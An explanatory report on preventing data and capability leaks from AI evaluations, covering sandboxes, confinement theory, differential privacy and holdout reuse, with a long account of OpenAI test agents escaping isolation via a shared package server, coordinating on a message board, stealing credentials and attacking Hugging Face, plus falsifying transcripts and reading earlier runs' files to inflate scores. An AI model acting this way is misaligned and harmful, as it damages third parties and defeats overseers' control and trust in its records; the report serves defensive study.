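# Preventing leaks of sensitive data and dangerous capabilities from AI evaluations and red-teaming

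## What an AI test environment contains and what can get out of it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The companies that build large models run evaluations throughout development, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, an American non-profit. Some evaluations measure ordinary skills, such as repairing software, and others measure dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do harm.

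A test of a dangerous ability has to contain something dangerous, or at least worth stealing, such as flawed software, passwords, or questions about pathogens along with their answers. Evaluators give this material to a model, often one that nobody outside the company has used, and record everything it does. Some of the material can reach people and systems that should not have it. Where it is kept and how it can leak depend on how the evaluation works.

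### One test, step by step

Evaluators tested early language models by sending them questions and checking the answers with a program. Many current tests are agentic, meaning the model works on a task for minutes or hours using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The evaluation environment is everything the evaluator puts around the model to run the test.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each is a capture-the-flag security exercise in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The model receives the source code of a real program, an input that triggers a flaw in it, and a short description of the flaw. By default, the evaluators withhold the patch, which would reveal the flaw's cause. The target is a running copy of the program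 in its own container, a walled-off part of a computer. The flag is stored in the same container, where the model has no legitimate access to it.

The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and runs it as an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results, and an evaluation harness, which starts the attempts, records them and adds up the scores. The harness sends the instructions, and the model replies with some reasoning and a request, such as to compile a file. The harness carries out the request and sends back the output, and the model makes its next request. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym averaged about 257 calls to the model and 50 minutes.

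The harness carries out the model's requests in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits any damage they cause. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework, the harness and the model both stay outside, and the harness sends commands in. Evaluators can overlook that locking the sandbox restricts only the work that happens inside it. A web-search tool that runs beside the harness keeps its internet connection however tightly the evaluator locks the sandbox, according to *Sandboxing*, AISI's technical documentation for Inspect.

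The last part of the environment is the grader. On ExploitGym, a program first checks the flag. A second AI agent then reads the transcript, the record of the model's actions and reasoning, and decides whether the model used the flaw that the task specified. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted because it captured the other 69 without using the specified flaw. Evaluators therefore need the transcript to score the test, and Anthropic advises readers not to trust any score until someone has read some transcripts. The transcript contains everything the model saw or wrote during the run.

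### Why testers switch safeguards off

Companies train released models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, which are separate programs that monitor traffic and block it. Both safeguards interfere with measuring what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the model never got beyond looking around. Without the filters, it solved 120 tasks. Testing only the filtered version would have shown that the filters worked on those prompts, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore argues that companies should publish results from before they add safeguards, to show the model's raw ability, as well as from after, to show whether the safeguards hold.

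Developers can easily switch off filters, but trained refusals are harder to remove. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times even in the unfiltered ExploitGym runs. Developers therefore sometimes train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual refusals. Even a helpful-only version can remain somewhat reluctant. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version planned to hold back detail in around 2% of the transcripts from one question about influenza.

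So the least restrained form of a model may exist only for testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The company wrote that after models in its tests had broken into the systems of real organisations.

Many dangerous-capability tests use a red-team dataset rather than a sandbox. Such a dataset is a collection of attacks on a model or of dangerous questions, with or without the model's answers. Developers keep their own. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful queries from the company's "refusal dataset". Independent researchers use public collections. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research group FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models of several sizes on biology questions from a set named WMDP-Bio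 and found that the larger models answered more of them correctly. Specialist firms also take part. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists SecureBio and Faculty.ai alongside tests of advanced biology.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and adversarial prompts can be narrow or recognisable as tests, and they use real conversations as a complement. These conversations contain whatever people pasted into the chat window, which may include sensitive data.

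### What is worth protecting

Personal data, the most familiar kind of sensitive material, enters a test when evaluators use real records or conversations, but it can also concern the evaluators themselves. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and asked it to find out what it could about its situation. The agent worked out the full name of the employee who was running it.

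Test environments contain credentials (passwords and access keys) because useful agents need accounts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent went through Apple's submission process for iPhone apps. The researchers set up email, GitHub and Apple Developer accounts for the test. Anyone who obtains a credential can use it until its owner cancels it.

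Test answers are sensitive because a test is no longer valid once the model has seen them. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by students, the harness never shows the agent the scoring rubric.

Hazardous knowledge includes the dangerous questions and answers in a red-team dataset and whatever the model produces during the test. Even a failed run can matter, because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a skilled attacker could finish an attack that a model left incomplete. Evaluators also can't list in advance what a model will produce. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws other than the intended one, so those transcripts describe weaknesses that nobody planted.

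The outputs of unreleased models are also sensitive, because they show rivals and attackers what upcoming models can do. When OpenAI let three outside researchers study a security incident in its tests, it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove non-public information from their report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Even model names can reveal sensitive information. AISI's sandboxed agent obtained a list of over a thousand fine-tuned models and used it to reconstruct a chronology of the institute's research.

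### Four routes out

The network is the most obvious way out, and an evaluator can open it by accident. When Inspect generates a sandbox configuration automatically, the sandbox has no network access. If an evaluator writes a custom configuration, for example to add a second machine, it replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that turns off the network. The underlying container software then allows outbound internet access by default. An open connection can also let data in. In one of the four incidents Anthropic eventually counted, Claude had been told it was offline, yet it reached a real company's database and several hundred rows of production data.

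A second route is through services that several runs share. Evaluators repeat each task many times, often in parallel, and runs that look separate may use the same file store or package server. Anthropic found that Claude was doing unexpectedly well on some internal tests because it was reading version history left by earlier runs. Nothing left the company, but the scores were inflated. Shared services can also carry far more information, as in the OpenAI incident, where roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared package repository.

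Test records can leak through storage or publication long after the test has ended. The clearest example comes from chat logs, which are the same kind of text as test transcripts. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey traced one access key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. A research dataset included the conversation, other datasets copied it, and the key ended up in 1,131 public datasets. Ayrey's employer, Truffle Security, makes the scanner he used and benefits if the problem looks large, but the scan also checked that the keys it counted still worked. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it, but a patient has no similar remedy when a diagnosis leaks.

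The fourth route is training. A developer may train a new model on transcripts of an old test, either deliberately or because they were on the web. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 referred to Jones Foods, an invented poultry company from a published experiment on deceptive behaviour. About 150,000 transcripts of that experiment had entered the model's training data without the instructions that explained the fiction, and the model had learned the fiction as fact. Further training mostly corrected this, but Anthropic could no longer rely on that experiment to test the new model. It began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. A canary string is a unique marker that developers can use to filter a file out of training data, but it only works if they search for it.

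The material that leaked in that case was harmless, but other leaks may not be, because models can repeat their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes how researchers got openly available models to reproduce examples from their training, sometimes with only a few trivial words changed.

### Data leaks, capability leaks and bad news

These routes can lead to two kinds of harm. A data leak occurs when sensitive information leaves the people and systems meant to hold it. A capability leak occurs when a test or its materials give a model or a person a dangerous ability they lacked.

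If a model writes a working attack during an ExploitGym run, nothing has leaked as long as the transcript stays with the evaluators and no one trains on it. The evaluators have learned that the model already had this ability, which is what they ran the test to find out. If an engineer left a private access key in the sandbox and the evaluators publish the transcript with the key in it, that is a data leak, whether or not the model completed the task. If the published transcript contains no secrets, but an attacker copies an attack from it that they could not have written themselves, that is a capability leak. It is also a capability leak if a developer trains a weaker model on the transcript and that model learns the technique.

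A data leak and a capability leak can happen together, as when a file of hazardous answers reaches someone who can use it, but they need different checks. Recognising a data leak requires knowing who was allowed to hold the information. For a capability leak, one has to know what the recipient could already do, which is much harder to establish.

### Realism and containment

Containment means keeping a test's effects and contents inside the test. AISI's guidance for Inspect classifies sandbox isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how hard it is to break out to the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. Containment also includes controlling who reads the transcripts and what developers train on.

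Realism is how closely a test resembles the conditions its result is meant to predict. An unrealistic test may produce an accurate but useless score. This is why Anthropic recommends that the agent in a test work in roughly the same way as the agent customers use. It is also why AISI deliberately gave models open internet access in some of its hacking tests because, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, a capable human attacker would have it.

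A realistic test can itself leak sensitive data, as a hypothetical case shows. A hospital wants an AI agent that reads patients' records, writes to their family doctors and books follow-up appointments. Before deploying it, the hospital wants to know how often the agent would send one patient's details to somebody else. In the most realistic test, the agent works on a copy of the live records with a working email account and a real login to the booking system. The result would be a very good predictor of how the agent behaves once deployed. But every mistake the test counted would disclose a real patient's details, and even a run without mistakes would leave a transcript containing patients' medical histories.

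The most contained test uses a dozen made-up patients, no network, and an email tool that returns "sent" without sending anything. It can't hurt anyone, but it leaves out most of what causes the mistake, such as two patients with the same name, a letter scanned into the wrong file, or a doctor who has moved to another practice. An agent could therefore score perfectly here and fail in its first week of real use. AISI cautions that stripping detail out of an environment, as this test does, can also reveal to an agent that it is in a test, and an agent with this evaluation awareness may behave differently than it would with real patients.

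Between these extremes, the hospital could connect the agent to a mail server that accepts messages but delivers none of them. It could also use synthetic data, artificial records that statistically resemble the real ones, though these carry privacy risks of their own. AISI describes its practice as "matching containment to the risk of the work", which would mean stricter containment for tests on real patient records than for tests on invented ones.

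Some precautions don't make the test less realistic. The hospital can start every run in a fresh sandbox, store the answer key on a different machine and limit who may open the transcripts, and the agent will still encounter the same patients and the same disorder. The fresh sandbox also makes the score more trustworthy, because nothing left over from an earlier run can affect it. Precautions that change what the agent sees or whom it can reach do make the test less realistic.

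## What theory says about limiting leaks

Computer scientists faced the conflict between containment and realism long before they tested AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run someone else's program on confidential data without letting it leak the data. He conceded that a program that works unconfined may stop working when confined. Later researchers defined a sealed system exactly and calculated how much information can escape through the results a test has to report.

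### Confinement and covert channels

In Lampson's setting, a customer calls a program, the service, that belongs to someone else. The service should return its result to the customer and send nothing to anyone else, including its owner. A customer can show others a wrong result, but a leak usually leaves no sign. An AI test has the same structure, with the evaluator as the customer, the model as the service and the task materials as the confidential data. Lampson had dishonest programs in mind, but a model can leak data through the same paths just by carrying out its task.

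Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce, such as its bill, which could hide a few bits of data in the amount charged. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light computing, which slows other programs on the machine in a pattern that one of them can observe. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send data through it reliably as long as the effect isn't zero. Later writers often use "covert channel" for storage channels too.

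The version history that Claude read in Anthropic's tests and the package repository that OpenAI's agents used as a message board were both storage channels, while a test score is a legitimate channel.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs the customer trusts and required any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. Under that rule, an evaluator who gives a model a package server must either trust the server or contain it. He also ruled out any memory between calls, which evaluators can prevent by using a fresh sandbox for every run. The customer should also decide in advance what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, by fixing the bill before the job starts or by having the operating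 system hold the program to a set pace.

Holding a program to a set pace hurts performance. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. To remove timing channels, each program would need a virtual clock that advanced only with its own activity, and even then its users would still have a sense of time from outside the system. In an AI test, a virtual clock would also distort any task in which timing matters, such as probing a network. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much data a covert channel can carry.

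### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it would mean for nothing to get through. They described a system as a machine that receives commands from several users and shows each user some output. Let w be the full sequence of commands that all users have given, and let out(w, u) be what user u then sees. A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every possible sequence w and every user u in G′,

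out(w, u) = out(w with all of G's commands deleted, u).

Under this definition, what one user does must not change what another can observe. A user can be a program, so the definition applies to two runs of a test as well as to two people.

Suppose runs A and B install software through a shared cache. If A has already fetched a package, B receives it in one second instead of ten. If A's commands were deleted from the history, B would wait ten seconds, so A has interfered with B even though neither run wrote a message. B needs a clock to notice the difference, and with a clock it can also notice its own work slowing down whenever A keeps their shared processor busy. A can also interfere with B through a shared log if B can read A's entries or even see the log's length. If neither run can read the log, they can't interfere with each other through it, but it still carries information to whoever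 opens it later.

An evaluator can't establish noninterference by reading one transcript, because the definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. A rule against contacting outside servers is easier to check, since a single forbidden connection in the log proves a violation. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states more generally that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

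Useful tests rarely fully meet the condition. The evaluator runs the test to learn from the model's actions, so those actions must affect what the evaluator sees. Parallel runs usually share processors and often a package server, because giving each run its own would cost more. If a test needs the live internet, the model's requests reach other people's machines by design.

Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows exceptions. A policy can state that two groups may communicate only through a named channel, and the system then has to satisfy noninterference everywhere else. In an AI test, the score and the transcript might be the only channels permitted between the sandbox and the evaluator's staff. Other slides from Purdue University use a stream cipher to show that noninterference can also be stricter than secrecy requires. An encrypted message changes the bits that an outsider sees, so it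 counts as interference even if the outsider can't learn anything from them.

### What a score gives away

A test that leaks nothing else still reveals its score. A message with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An exact score on 1,000 right-or-wrong items has 1,001 possible values, so each submission reveals at most about 10 bits. Rounding the score to the nearest 5% leaves 21 possible values and lowers the limit to about 4.4 bits.

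If each of the 1,000 items has two possible answers, the complete answer key contains 1,000 bits. Deducing it with certainty would take at least 101 exact scores, or 228 rounded ones. In practice it would take more, because some scores are much more likely than others. Random guesses almost always score between 450 and 550, so each score reveals only about 6 bits on average.

A test can become misleading long before anyone knows its answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with artificial data in which there was nothing to learn. The data consisted of 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, which are set aside for testing. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the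 label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier, which scored above 63% on the holdout records. The analyst had followed a common procedure and had never seen the holdout labels directly, but the score was inflated because the same holdout records were used both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

Their paper also shows how feedback, measured in bits, weakens a test. Suppose that any model chosen without feedback has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score. If the developer has received k bits of feedback, at most 2ᵏ feedback histories could have led to the next model, so the chance of a misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times larger. One exact score on 1,000 items allows 1,001 histories, which raises the limit to about one in a thousand. Two exact scores allow about a million histories, which raises the limit to about 100%, so it no longer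 gives any assurance. With 21-level scores, this happens after the fifth score. These are worst cases, and feedback does not weaken the test if the developer ignores it.

### Reusing a hidden test safely

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm they describe as a reusable holdout. It needs a training set that the analyst can see and a holdout set that the analyst can't. When the analyst asks how well a model does, Thresholdout compares the model's averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the model has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned accidents of the training data. Thresholdout then returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

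With high probability, every answer lies within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out. This guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each question based on all earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from the same source.

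However, the constants in the proof are so large that the theorem requires about 69 million holdout records to guarantee answers within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, for 1,000 questions and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend their theoretical settings for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result using only 10,000 holdout records. This is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation of one strategy, whereas the theorem covers every strategy.

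Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Their mechanism releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A margin of five percentage points allows only about twenty improvements, however many times the team submits. By the counting argument in their proof, 1,000 submissions then reveal at most about 360 bits in total. Over the same number of submissions, exact scores on 1,000 items could reveal nearly 10,000 bits, and scores with only 21 possible values could reveal about 4,400.

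Blum and Hardt proved that with ordinary scores, a participant who knows nothing about the task can inflate a result by an amount that grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. This holds even if scores are rounded, as long as the rounding is finer than 1/√n. For 4,000 items, that threshold is about 1.6 percentage points, and the competition site Kaggle was rounding to 0.001 points. The error of their Ladder mechanism grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. On a 4,000-item test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 13%. No mechanism can guarantee an error below order √((log k)/n).

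In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the error expected by chance. But the Ladder's theorem requires roughly 72,000 items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the best score is within ten points of the truth after 1,000 submissions with a five-point margin. Most AI tests are far smaller, so an evaluator who adopts the Ladder is relying mainly on the simulations.

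Overfitting may also be less common in practice than in the worst case. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that participants who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

The Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that entered several versions of a model under different names would have the same advantage as a participant with several accounts. The Ladder also suits competitions better than safety tests. If a new version of a model refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one, the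 evaluator needs to know, but the Ladder would repeat the earlier, better score. Neither method helps if the developer also receives the transcripts, which can contain the test questions.

### Differential privacy

Limiting the number of bits released protects a test with many items, but not necessarily a person, since a single bit can reveal whether someone has a disease. Dwork observes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that publishing accurate statistics without exposing individuals would be difficult even if every problem of access and information flow had been solved. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one record can affect what is published.

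Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something about it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding, removing or changing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. The value of δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would count as differentially private.

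What counts as one record, which the US standards agency NIST calls the *unit of privacy*, is a separate decision. In the hospital test described earlier, the unit could be one letter or one patient. If it is one letter, a patient with thirty letters in the test has much weaker protection than ε indicates.

The privacy blogger Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the definition with a survey about drug use. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user says yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. ε is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that a participant uses drugs, but with enough answers the researcher can estimate the true rate by subtracting the expected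 number of random ones.

The definition also limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. If δ is zero and the attacker already knows every other record, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the published result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) confident that the person is in the data.

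| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee allows an attacker to be nearly certain. A real attacker may not reach that point, since few know every record but one. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) proves tighter limits for less-informed attackers attempting harder attacks, based on their chance of success before they see the output. But a data holder who relies on those limits has to make assumptions about what attackers know.

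Under basic composition, privacy losses add up over repeated releases, so the total ε and total δ are the sums of the individual values. If the hospital publishes ten results from the same patients, each with ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the total is ε = 1 and δ of one in 100,000. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts from even odds can then reach at most 73% confidence. Ten releases with ε = 1 each give a total of 10 and raise that cap to 99.995%, although each release alone would cap it at 73%.

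Dwork and colleagues also state a more refined theorem that gives a lower total for many small releases. For a thousand releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10, while the refined theorem gives about 1.8 but adds one in a million to δ. For the ten releases at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives the lower total.

Protecting privacy makes published results less accurate. A standard way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε before publishing it. If the agent sent three letters to the wrong person and the hospital chose ε = 0.1, the noise would have an average size of ten and hide the failure the test was meant to find. Slides on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list the greater effect of noise on small groups as a separate hazard.

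Thresholdout uses the same mathematics, with test items in place of patients. The noise it adds limits how much any single holdout record can influence the answers, which also stops the analyst from fitting a model to those records.

Differential privacy does not guarantee that re-identifying a person in a database will be impossible, though NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises this. A buyer would need to know ε, δ, the unit of privacy and the number of planned releases to judge the vendor's claim.

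### Dangerous facts and single actions

All these results measure information about records or between parties, not how much harm the information can do. Dwork (2011) tells of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she had taken part, so the study harmed her without violating differential privacy. Similarly, if a hundred transcripts all describe the same way to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing one barely changes a summary of them, so a differentially private summary could still reveal the method.

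Differential privacy gives weaker protection to secrets that appear in many records. When δ is zero, the guarantee for a group of k records is k times ε. An access key that appears in 500 transcripts therefore gets an ε of 50 from a procedure with ε = 0.1, which is no useful protection. Differential privacy also does not protect the original transcripts if someone breaks into the server that holds them, as the NIST slides point out.

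Noninterference has a similar limit. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded what a person can infer from information they are allowed to see. If the policy lets an engineer read transcripts and one of them contains a working attack, the system satisfies the policy even if the engineer could never have written the attack. Measuring a leak in bits doesn't capture the danger either, because learning whether a particular method works takes only one bit and could save an attacker months.

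An action can do harm even if it reveals nothing. A command to delete a company's database is a few dozen characters long and may reveal nothing about the test to the company. Strict noninterference between the model and the company would forbid the command, but a policy that permits an internet connection would allow it. A limit on the connection's capacity would block the command only if the limit were so tight that the connection was useless.

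## Isolated test runs that shared a server: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. However, the agents all installed software from the same package server. Sharing a package server can cause test runs to affect each other accidentally, but these agents used it deliberately, first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

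Two long accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the period from the spring to the company's response in July. Wijk and colleagues analysed the agents' messages and reasoning from the days around the attack. Two of them are from METR and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### The first notes, May 2026

OpenAI trained and tested models in the same research environment, where each run had its own container. Many tasks required software libraries, but OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public package sites. It hosted a commercial package server, Artifactory, inside the environment and had the agents fetch software from it.

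The package server was a containment measure. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either trust it or confine it. It was a poor candidate for trust because many runs shared a login that let them both read and write files on the server. Wijk and colleagues also understand that the software was not designed to keep users' activity separate.

The notes began in training runs with broken tasks. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but wrote a file to the server while trying. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database that was missing. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. By May 13, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could use the server as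 a message board without hacking anything, because the shared login allowed them to write to it.

### Warnings in May, June and July

On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed prohibited internet access. The server stayed in use, and on June 11 OpenAI began training a new experimental model that had access to it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI was training this model to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release it.

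On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the supposedly isolated agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

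The run continued until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server had no old messages, new runs no longer received the shared login, and OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about. It also reported the administrator flaw to the server's manufacturer, JFrog. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that there was a message board or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

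The repair dealt with a compromised server, but the runs still shared a server, and the test still included tasks that agents could not solve.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders had identified the board on June 27, so "missed" describes the leaders better than the responders. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also describes cheating as a common problem in training and evaluation, which may be why another case did not seem like a reason to stop a test.

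### The attack, July 8 to 13

The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw in the rebuilt server. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an ExploitGym task found a new way to leave messages and used it to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

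By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing without the filters that normally block hacking.

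On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Ayrey's scan had counted leaks of this kind. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain the company's own credentials and then run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked servers).

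Early on July 12, a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, including all the agents that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

### What got out

The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and internal messaging. They posted some of these credentials on the board, where hundreds of other agents could read them. Output from Hugging Face's machines, including temporary credentials, also passed through a dataset that was public at the time. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to what OpenAI calls limited internal data.

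Agents copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. One obtained a private 16 MB archive belonging to CyberGym, a related security benchmark, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public Hugging Face dataset. The encryption limited what others could learn from the archive. A GPT-5.6 agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI doesn't mention any encryption of those rows. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but a benchmark's owners can't take back test material once somebody has copied it.

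Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The agents also took over a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored stolen material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Modal said its platform was not compromised.

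### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On July 16, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

Its investigators wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried other companies' commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to a model they could run on their own computers, which also meant that the credentials in the log never left the company.

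On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own research infrastructure, part of which agents were taking over. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored with the unnamed company, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials.

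Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison recounts that this was how OpenAI learned that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym that day, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It told the public about the incident on July 21.

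The agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI's own systems held all this time. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The agreed period for their review was June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The scope did not include the May notes, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the warnings, so the history of those events relies on OpenAI's own account.

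The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and checked samples of its work. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

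The records also had gaps. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. When OpenAI collected the copy of the board on July 20, agents already had enough access to alter it, although nothing suggests that they did.

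OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they made some decisions about drafting and OpenAI's redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

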